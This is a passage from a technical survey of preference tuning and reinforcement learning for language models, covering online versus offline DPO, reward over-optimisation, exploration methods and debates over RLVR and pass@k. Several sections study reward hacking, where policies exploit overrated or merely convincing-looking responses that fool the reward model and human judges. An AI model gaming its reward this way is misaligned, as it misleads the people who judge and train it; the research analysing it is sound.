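Suppose a response can begin in two ways, each with 100 possible continuations. After the first opening, one continuation has reward 5 and the other 99 have reward 0. After the second, all 100 have reward 1. The sums of exp(reward) are about 247 and 272, so the policy should choose the first opening 48% of the time. A reward model needs only a rule for scoring finished responses, but the policy must learn a probability that depends on the rewards of all 200. In Swamy and colleagues' maze example, comparing a few successful routes with failures may be enough to learn what counts as success,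 while learning the policy directly requires learning the best direction at every square.

In summarisation experiments with best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected responses almost as good as those selected by one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model brought no visible improvement. This suggests that the rule for judging a summary is fairly simple.

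They then predicted that online training would lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than writing, and tested two cases:

| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO after offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| ROUGE-L as reward, score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage nearly vanished when responses were only two words long. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, where a second epoch of offline DPO did slightly better (0.358). In a two-word response, at most one word can follow any choice, so the policy is about as simple as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a particular human-written one. To predict that score exactly, a model would have to know the hidden human-written summary, and a model that knew it could easily write a perfect summary.

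Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and an offline method is less likely to go wrong. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model without access to the hidden summary will probably rank responses poorly. If online training needs an accurate reward model, for whatever reason, we would expect no gain on that task.

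The hypothesis also implies that the gap would disappear with unlimited preference data, because the pairs would then determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. (In the later version's main results, the gap between the same two methods is about six.) They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy, which may be right, but then the experiment couldn't have contradicted their hypothesis.

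The explanation is still promising for rare responses that only combine features of ordinary ones, as in the ten-token example. A reward model that has learned the rule in that example will correctly score a response with ten good tokens, even though nobody has labelled one. But if the best responses depend on a feature that ordinary ones never show, the model's scores for them are unreliable because its training data doesn't cover that feature.

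### An error that the average hides

As the analysis of best-of-N showed, a reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare responses. Training a policy against it can then make those responses common. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 1 about a set of responses with probability 0.0001 under the reference policy, and exact about everything else. Its mean squared error is 0.0001 over the reference policy's responses, but 1 over those of a new policy that always answers from that set, because the same error is now ten thousand times as frequent.

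Optimisation makes this shift likely whenever the error is an overestimate. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the reference model might also produce a worthless kind of response with probability 0.0001, which the reward model scores at 1.5, compared with 1 for excellent responses. The root-mean-square error on the reference policy's output would be only 0.015. The next table gives the optimal KL-regularised policy for these scores at different values of the penalty weight β.

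| β | Excellent responses | Overrated responses | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 55% | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 93% | 1.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | over 99.9% | 1.50 | 0.0005 |

The estimated reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises and then falls, which is called reward over-optimisation. With exact scores, β = 0.1 would make 96% of responses excellent, but a penalty weak enough to let the policy produce rare good responses also lets it produce worthless ones that are ten times rarer when their estimated scores are too high. Best-of-N has the same problem at large $N$, as its regret bound showed.

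### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect systematically at OpenAI. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

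$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

At equal KL, PPO had both gained less and over-optimised less than best-of-N, but this doesn't make PPO safer. Best-of-N changes the policy only by selecting for reward, whereas PPO's updates can also change it in ways unrelated to reward, and these changes also increase KL. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.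 This is also a reason for caution about Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at equal KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, such as much longer ones. Random error in the scores can't explain it. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

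Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons were more robust, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same data gave no improvement.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with three contrastive losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL from the reference grew, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. When the KL penalty was weak, the best result often came after only a quarter of the first epoch. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and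 showed little or none with the largest model.

In DPO the faulty reward is the implicit one, which the preference pairs don't determine for most responses. Even in a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A developer would struggle to notice this from the training statistics, because neither the loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward was much related to the win rate.

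So offline training faces the same danger as on-policy training. But an on-policy method produces the doubtful responses during training, when someone can inspect them.

### How far a dataset supports the search

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $f$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

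$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2fM)\}}.$$

The first limit, $K$, applies even to a developer who knows every reward exactly. The second limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2fM$ suit the prompt. All other responses are average as far as anyone can know, so the best possible choice is the best of those $2fM$. The highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

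A KL budget much above $\ln(fM)$ is therefore useless in this model. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by 2.3 nats. Reaching a set of responses that is ten times rarer also takes 2.3 more nats, so each tenfold increase in rarity requires about ten times as much preference data.

In the theory, the gain levels off when the data run out, because an ideal reward estimate gives every unseen response an average score. The gain falls in real experiments, which requires a reward model that overrates some unfamiliar responses.

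The assumption of independent rewards is severe because it rules out learning about one response from another, which is the reason for training a reward model. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the law on real networks. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the labels and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached on new prompts.

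For the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. However, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. If the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ law held without an offset and with $f = 1$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

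Aouad and colleagues drew at most 8,192 responses per prompt, so best-of-N moved at most about 8 nats from the reference. They also tested reweighted samples from the reference policy and got similar results, but they didn't train a policy or use human labels. On-policy training can move much further than 8 nats from the reference, and it is unknown whether the law holds there.

### Which remedies add information?

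KL penalties, pessimism and ensembles all use the existing preference data, and only fresh labels add to it. The next table applies some of these remedies to the example with overrated responses, with β = 0.1 except where stated.

| Remedy | Excellent responses | Overrated responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 93% |
| Stronger KL penalty, β = 0.15 | 20% | 55% |
| Stronger KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
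| Pessimism, 10,000 pairs | 66% | 8% |
| Pessimism, 1,000 pairs | 2% | 0% |
| Fresh labels that correct the faulty score | 96% | 0.0004% |

A KL penalty discourages every response that is rare under the reference model, good or bad. The best β depends on reward-model errors that the developer can't see, and the developer can't tell from the estimated reward when the penalty is too weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty produced a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurable gain in the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

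Pessimism lowers a response's score according to how uncertain the score is. In the table, the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of similar responses in the data. Among 10,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 20 responses are excellent and 2 are overrated. Their scores fall to about 0.78 and 0.79 respectively, and the excellent responses end up more likely because they were ten times as common to begin with. With 1,000 pairs, only about two responses are excellent and probably none are overrated. The penalty then excludes overrated responses, but it also lowers the scores of excellent ones so much that the policy hardly uses them. InferenceTimePessimism and χ² preference optimisation also restrain rare responses, whether good or bad.

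Developers can't count "similar responses" as neatly in free text, so they need another measure of uncertainty. They can train an ensemble of reward models with different random starts, then use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. This works when the models err in different directions. But if every pair in the dataset favours the longer reply, all the models may learn that longer is better, and their agreement will look like confidence. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and others and Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, though according to the second paper's title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

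New labels help because the policy's own samples are more likely to contain the comparisons needed to correct the reward model, which are those between an excellent response and an overrated one. Only one in five million pairs from the reference policy contains both, compared with about 12 in every 100 once the policy has reached the state in the table's first row. A small batch of new labels at that point therefore improves the reward model more than a very large addition to the original dataset would. Alternating between collecting labels, refitting the reward model and training the policy is known as iterated RLHF.

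Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

$$d(\alpha - \gamma\ln d + \gamma\ln k).$$

The gain over a single stage is $\gamma d\ln k$, so it is larger for policies that have to move further, as they do when the best responses are rare. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount to the gain. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ stay constant across stages and that the distances $d$ add up, but Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. They also expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

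New judgements correct the reward model only to the extent that they are right. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. A policy that has learned to produce such responses will keep scoring highly, however often developers refit the reward model.

Fresh labels also correct overestimates much more reliably than underestimates, because the policy produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates, and the judges soon see them. If the reward model underrates the excellent responses, the policy produces them even less often than the reference model did, so the judges may never see one and correct the error.

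## When does on-policy optimisation also fail to find the best responses?

On-policy training can learn only from samples that score differently from one another. Suppose the scorer in the ten-token example gives a reward of 1 only when all ten tokens are good, which has probability $10^{-10}$ under the reference policy, and 0 otherwise. A batch of a million samples then has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a success. Without one, every score is 0 and a REINFORCE step leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch has the same chance. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because every score is already correct.

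### Small probabilities, small gradients

Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but even the exact gradient is tiny here. With an all-or-nothing reward, the expected reward equals the probability of success, $p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p.$$

Supervised training on successful responses, sampled in proportion to their probability under the policy, would follow $\nabla\ln p$. The policy gradient points in the same direction but is only $p$ times as long. This holds for any network.

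If each response has an independent score $\theta_y$ that a softmax turns into a probability, a similar formula covers any reward:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient on a response's score can't exceed the response's own probability.

Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0. The next table gives the training time (learning rate times number of steps) needed to raise the better response's probability to 50%, assuming small steps and exact gradients.

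| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Supervised training on the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 5 billion | 12 |

Policy-gradient training takes a time of about $1/(2p)$, where $p$ is the response's probability under the reference model, so a response that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Supervised training time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, but someone has to supply the response.

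Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem. GRPO divides each score by the spread within its group, so one success among eight samples produces a large update. But at a success probability of $p = 0.001$, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success, and the others produce no update. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which the model keeps improving on easy problems but stops learning on hard ones.

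*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) extends the result beyond all-or-nothing rewards. It proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward's standard deviation over the policy's responses is small, including under PPO. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 0.03 at $p = 0.001$. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, but prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient.

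### A perfect ranking can be a poor guide

Two reward models can rank all responses identically and still differ greatly in how well they guide a search. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. In the ten-token example, a reward equal to the share of good tokens and the all-or-nothing reward both give the all-good response the top score, but their variances under the reference policy are 0.009 and $10^{-10}$ respectively.

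Their first theorem gives a minimum time for policy-gradient training to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\left(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective also vanish when the variance is low, which rules out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. The bound is probably far from tight for very rare responses. In the two-response example, the time grows in proportion to 1/variance, much faster than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't cover batches in which every sample scores zero.

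For policies with an independent score for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives a single good response a much higher reward than all others. Even then, their upper bound on training time is inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, since a reward model that separates one policy's usual responses may give nearly equal rewards to another policy's responses.

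They tested this with Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. A large reward model, ArmoRM, defined the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked responses in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards, adjusted to a common scale.

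| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the unflattened true reward did worse than training on one of its imitations. With longer training, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner, and over-optimising them could lower the true reward.

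Across the six reward models other than the true reward, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Six models is a small sample, and one was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which lowers the correlation with accuracy. Best-of-N sampling would have treated the true and flattened rewards identically, because it uses only the order of the scores.

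High variance helps only if the score differences reflect real quality. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. Razin and colleagues did not vary how rare the best responses were. Their results show that a reward must give clearly different scores to the responses a policy already produces, which is a different requirement from scoring the best response correctly.

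### When partial credit is enough

A developer can create useful differences in reward by giving credit for progress. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, had about a 0.5% chance of producing the target solution. Training that rewarded only the complete solution failed. A dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, raised the success rate to nearly 50%.

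In another experiment, the dense reward grew exponentially with each correct step. The base model reached the target solution over 90% of the time, and some of its solutions combined partial steps in new ways. But when the experimenters first trained the model to avoid the solution, it never produced a complete solution under either reward. With the dense reward, it made partial progress, and its average score rose to about 0.6.

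Partial credit can also lead to the wrong place. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming tasks on which none of the base model's samples passed every test. Rewarding only complete success failed. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first but soon levelled off, perhaps because programs could pass the easier tests without the key idea. Training first on the share of tests passed and then only on complete success worked: after a long flat period, the model suddenly found the strategy, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points. (This measure is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct.)

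On-policy optimisation can fail even on tasks that are not difficult for people. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses a simple graph search task. When the base model's reward was always zero, every method tested failed, including some designed for this situation. One of these, which trains a model to do well under best-of-N sampling, solved an easier version of the task where initial failures were less common. On the harder version, its negative gradients became so large that the model repeated a single character. A stronger KL penalty at the start kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

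### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

If the sampled responses don't indicate how to improve the policy, an algorithm can deliberately try responses whose quality is uncertain. Theorists call this active or deliberate exploration. On-policy DPO explores only passively. It samples from its policy and finds better responses only if they happen to be sampled.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive exploration can fail even with only two possible responses. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Nearly every pair then contains the ordinary response twice. The two terms in the DPO loss cancel, so the policy learns nothing and the next pair is likely to be the same. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which on-policy DPO has a substantial chance of staying at least 1/8 below the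 optimal objective value for

$$T = \tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Offline DPO fails on the same problem. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from the usual gap between online and offline methods, because here the reference policy's poor coverage defeats both.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another, $\tilde y$. A judge compares them, and the algorithm then minimises

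$$\alpha\sum_i \ln\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) + \text{the DPO loss on all pairs so far}.$$

The first term, the exploration bonus, lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy has already written, so some probability moves to other responses. The DPO loss counteracts this if the comparisons show that the reference policy's responses were better. When there are only two responses and all the pairs so far are uninformative, the bonus moves the policy towards the untried response. The next pair then probably contains both responses, and its label shows which is better.

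The bonus can also be seen as optimism. In the formula behind DPO, a response's reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus $\beta\ln Z(x)$, the highest objective value achievable for the prompt. If the reward of ordinary responses is fixed, giving them less probability amounts to assuming that this value is higher, and so that better responses exist elsewhere. If that assumption is wrong, the new comparisons correct it.

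The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, not on how well the reference policy covers the best responses. Coverability is the smallest $C$ for which some distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any available policy gives it. With two responses, $C$ is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference. But if there are ten billion unrelated responses and, for each one, some available policy always gives that response, then $C$ is ten billion. Unless responses share features, a bonus for novelty can't show which untried response to try first.

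The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of training, with two responses per prompt in each round.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO's advantage on the two chat benchmarks was just over two points. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the win rate by three or four points, so the chat results are weak evidence for the bonus. The benchmarks also don't measure how rare the best responses were, so they hardly test the case where the theory predicts the greatest benefit.

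### Fewer judgements, but as many samples

Exploration can reduce the number of judgements needed without reducing the number of samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the two separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They study policies that reweight the reference according to $d$ features of each response. They measure coverage by $C_\infty$, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference. In the one-in-a-thousand example with $\beta = 0.1$, $C_\infty$ is about 960.

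In the worst case, on-policy DPO needs a number of reward labels that grows with $C_\infty$. XPO avoids this. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm must either obtain labels for at least an eighth as many responses as exist or draw a number of samples on the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_\infty\right\}.$$

The lower bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class. In the proof, one excellent response is hidden, and a policy produces it often only if its parameters are nearly right. The algorithm can either search blindly through parameter settings, which takes time exponential in $d$, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears.

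This doesn't contradict the ten-token example, in which partial credit made an extremely rare response reachable with a few hundred samples. The reward there depended on a single feature, the share of good tokens, so $d = 1$. The first term in the bound is then about 1, which imposes no real limit. Poor coverage is a barrier only when the algorithm doesn't know which of many directions leads to better responses.

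Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few reward labels and comes close to the minimum number of samples in its dependence on coverage. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy but labels a pair only when the two responses differ in a way that the labelled pairs don't yet cover. The number of labels in this phase therefore depends on the number of features and the required precision, not on the number of pairs drawn. The algorithm then fits a reward model and ignores its predictions for differences that the data cover poorly. Finally, it filters further draws from the reference policy to find responses that score well, labels some of them and refits the model. Each answer from the finished policy still takes roughly $C_\infty$ draws, so much of the sampling that best-of-N requires remains.

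Moving this sampling burden into training isn't straightforward, because XPO's bonus makes its loss non-convex, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can minimise it efficiently in general. Within the same framework, Foster and colleagues show that no method that explores only with trained policies from the class can both use few labels and guarantee a reasonable running time. This is again a worst-case result, and neural networks often train well on losses that have no guarantee.

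Exploring one token at a time can sharply reduce the computation needed. In the ten-token example, a policy that always answers well makes the all-good responses $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference model, but it makes no single token more than ten times as likely given the previous ones. Foster and colleagues prove that the smaller, token-level ratio can replace the larger one if the policy class can represent the optimal policy token by token.

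Later methods use simpler measures of novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations to select varied responses, without training an extra network. Its algorithm, RepExp, is a practical simplification of a theoretical method for exploring at test time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for final answers that the policy has rarely given. Counting answers is feasible in mathematics because the samples for a problem usually contain a limited number of distinct answers. The bonus improved test results at every number of attempts measured. The method can't be applied directly to essays or conversation because it requires a manageable set of answers that can be checked automatically.

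### Does training find solutions the base model could not?

Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training of reasoning models reaches rare responses in practice. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a final answer or runs tests. The base model, from which training starts, serves as the reference policy.

The dispute centres on pass@k. For a problem with success probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as the chance of a hit in best-of-N. It assumes that a correct answer would be recognised, so it measures what the model can produce and leaves out the difficulty of choosing. Researchers usually draw $n \ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

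$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. When $k = n$, this is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and allowed $k$ attempts per problem, with $k$ up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Tests on programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

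Yue et al. (2025) conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent and does not add new ones. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a range of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

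Their more controlled comparison is less one-sided. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++, a variant of REINFORCE | 28.0% | 69.7% |

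PPO and Reinforce++ more than doubled the single-attempt score without reducing pass@256. On a second benchmark, MATH500, all six algorithms tested finished with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. These gains amount to a few problems and could be chance, but they don't support the claim that RLVR always narrows what a model can solve. The decline under longer GRPO training is clearer, reaching about 43 problems by step 450.

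Neither a KL penalty nor a higher sampling temperature prevented the drop in pass@$k$ at large $k$. A small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty should keep the policy near its starting point. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the difference. Drawing 32 samples per prompt during training instead of 8 improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

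### What pass@k can detect

A softmax model gives every response some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually include a correct answer. It is more useful to compare how likely the solution was before and after training, which pass@k can measure only within a certain range.

| Success probability before | After | pass@256 before | After |
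|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ | almost 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 23% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 92% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A ten-thousandfold improvement in the first row and a large improvement in the last are both barely detectable. When the chance of producing a solution falls from 1% to 0.05%, the model appears to have lost that solution, although it can still produce it. An average over problems can also hide gains on some problems that are offset by losses on others.

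Wrong reasoning can also reach a correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model solved seven of these, and of the six they could judge, five had at least one valid solution. The trained model solved six, four of them validly. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the sample is tiny. The programming results are more reliable because a guess seldom passes a full set of tests. A limit on response length can cause the opposite error by cutting off correct solutions, which makes a problem look harder than it is. *POPE* therefore lets Qwen3-4B-Instruct write up to 32,000 tokens before classing a problem as hard (pass@k close to zero).

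Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the average token is. They infer from this that the base model was likely to write those solutions. But even with a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of only about $10^{-79}$, so low perplexity doesn't show that correct solutions have a high total probability. The test also covered only two problems.

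Pass@k is also limited for preference tuning because it counts every correct answer equally. A model could keep a perfect score while no longer producing its clearest or most original solutions.

### Gains and losses on different problems

A later paper, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), tracks individual questions instead of comparing averages. It counts how many questions gain or lose a verified success within a fixed number of samples after training. Across the models and benchmarks it evaluated, more questions lost one than gained one. Some trained models became more varied in their choice of tokens but less varied in their final answers, so varied wording doesn't show that a model is exploring different solutions.

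*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 samples. A non-trivial fraction became solvable during training, both on a mathematics validation set and on a separate benchmark, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. Some apparent gains would occur even without training, because the problems were selected for the base model's failures. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 goes unsolved in 256 samples 77% of the time, and another 256 samples from the unchanged model would solve it 23% of the time. Only gains beyond those expected from a second batch of base-model samples can therefore be attributed to training.

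The fall in pass@k may come from problems where correct solutions are rare but not absent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and traces the fall to these problems. In its simplified theory, training settles on a common wrong approach before the samples include the rare correct one. Under GRPO, a group of samples with no successes produces no update, so some of the damage probably comes from updates on other prompts, which change the same parameters. The paper's remedy protects rare solutions that the base model already has but doesn't find new ones.

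Training could also plausibly help a model solve new problems without teaching it any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised the accuracy per step to 95%, the model would succeed 36% of the time.

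The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions that are already likely, which can narrow the range of problems the model can solve, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen that range. In the GRPO runs in Yue and colleagues' comparison, however, pass@256 was still falling at step 450. Either those runs were too short to reach the second stage, or the stages depend on the algorithm and the training problems.

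*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's output distribution but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This is relevant to whether the model reasons differently, but a rare response can become common through a change in the output distribution alone.

The choice of training problems also seems to matter. When *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* restricted updates to a group labelled 0/8, presumably problems on which all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This group can include problems that the model sometimes solves, since a problem with a 1% success rate produces eight failures in a row 92% of the time. Training could find successes to reinforce on such problems, but would almost certainly find none if the success probability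 were $10^{-10}$.

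## Can better data or occasional sampling replace on-policy training?

People or a stronger model can write an excellent response to every prompt, even when such responses are too rare to find by sampling from the reference policy. Adding these responses to the training data fixes preference-data coverage in the broad sense, because the data now contain the responses that matter. But coverage gets worse by Tajwar and colleagues' narrow measure, because the reference policy gives the new responses a low probability.

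Adding responses from outside the reference policy doesn't change reward-reference alignment. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the always-excellent policy is still 6.9 nats from the reference policy. But outside responses can make the comparisons more informative. If one response in each pair comes from an expert and the other from the reference policy, almost every pair compares an excellent response with an ordinary one, instead of about two in 1,000.

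### What DPO aims at when two sources write the pairs

Suppose the preferred responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently from another, $\pi_l$. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

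To see why, take any two responses $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ preferred to $b$ appear in the data in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ preferred to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the first product to the second, which gives the formula.

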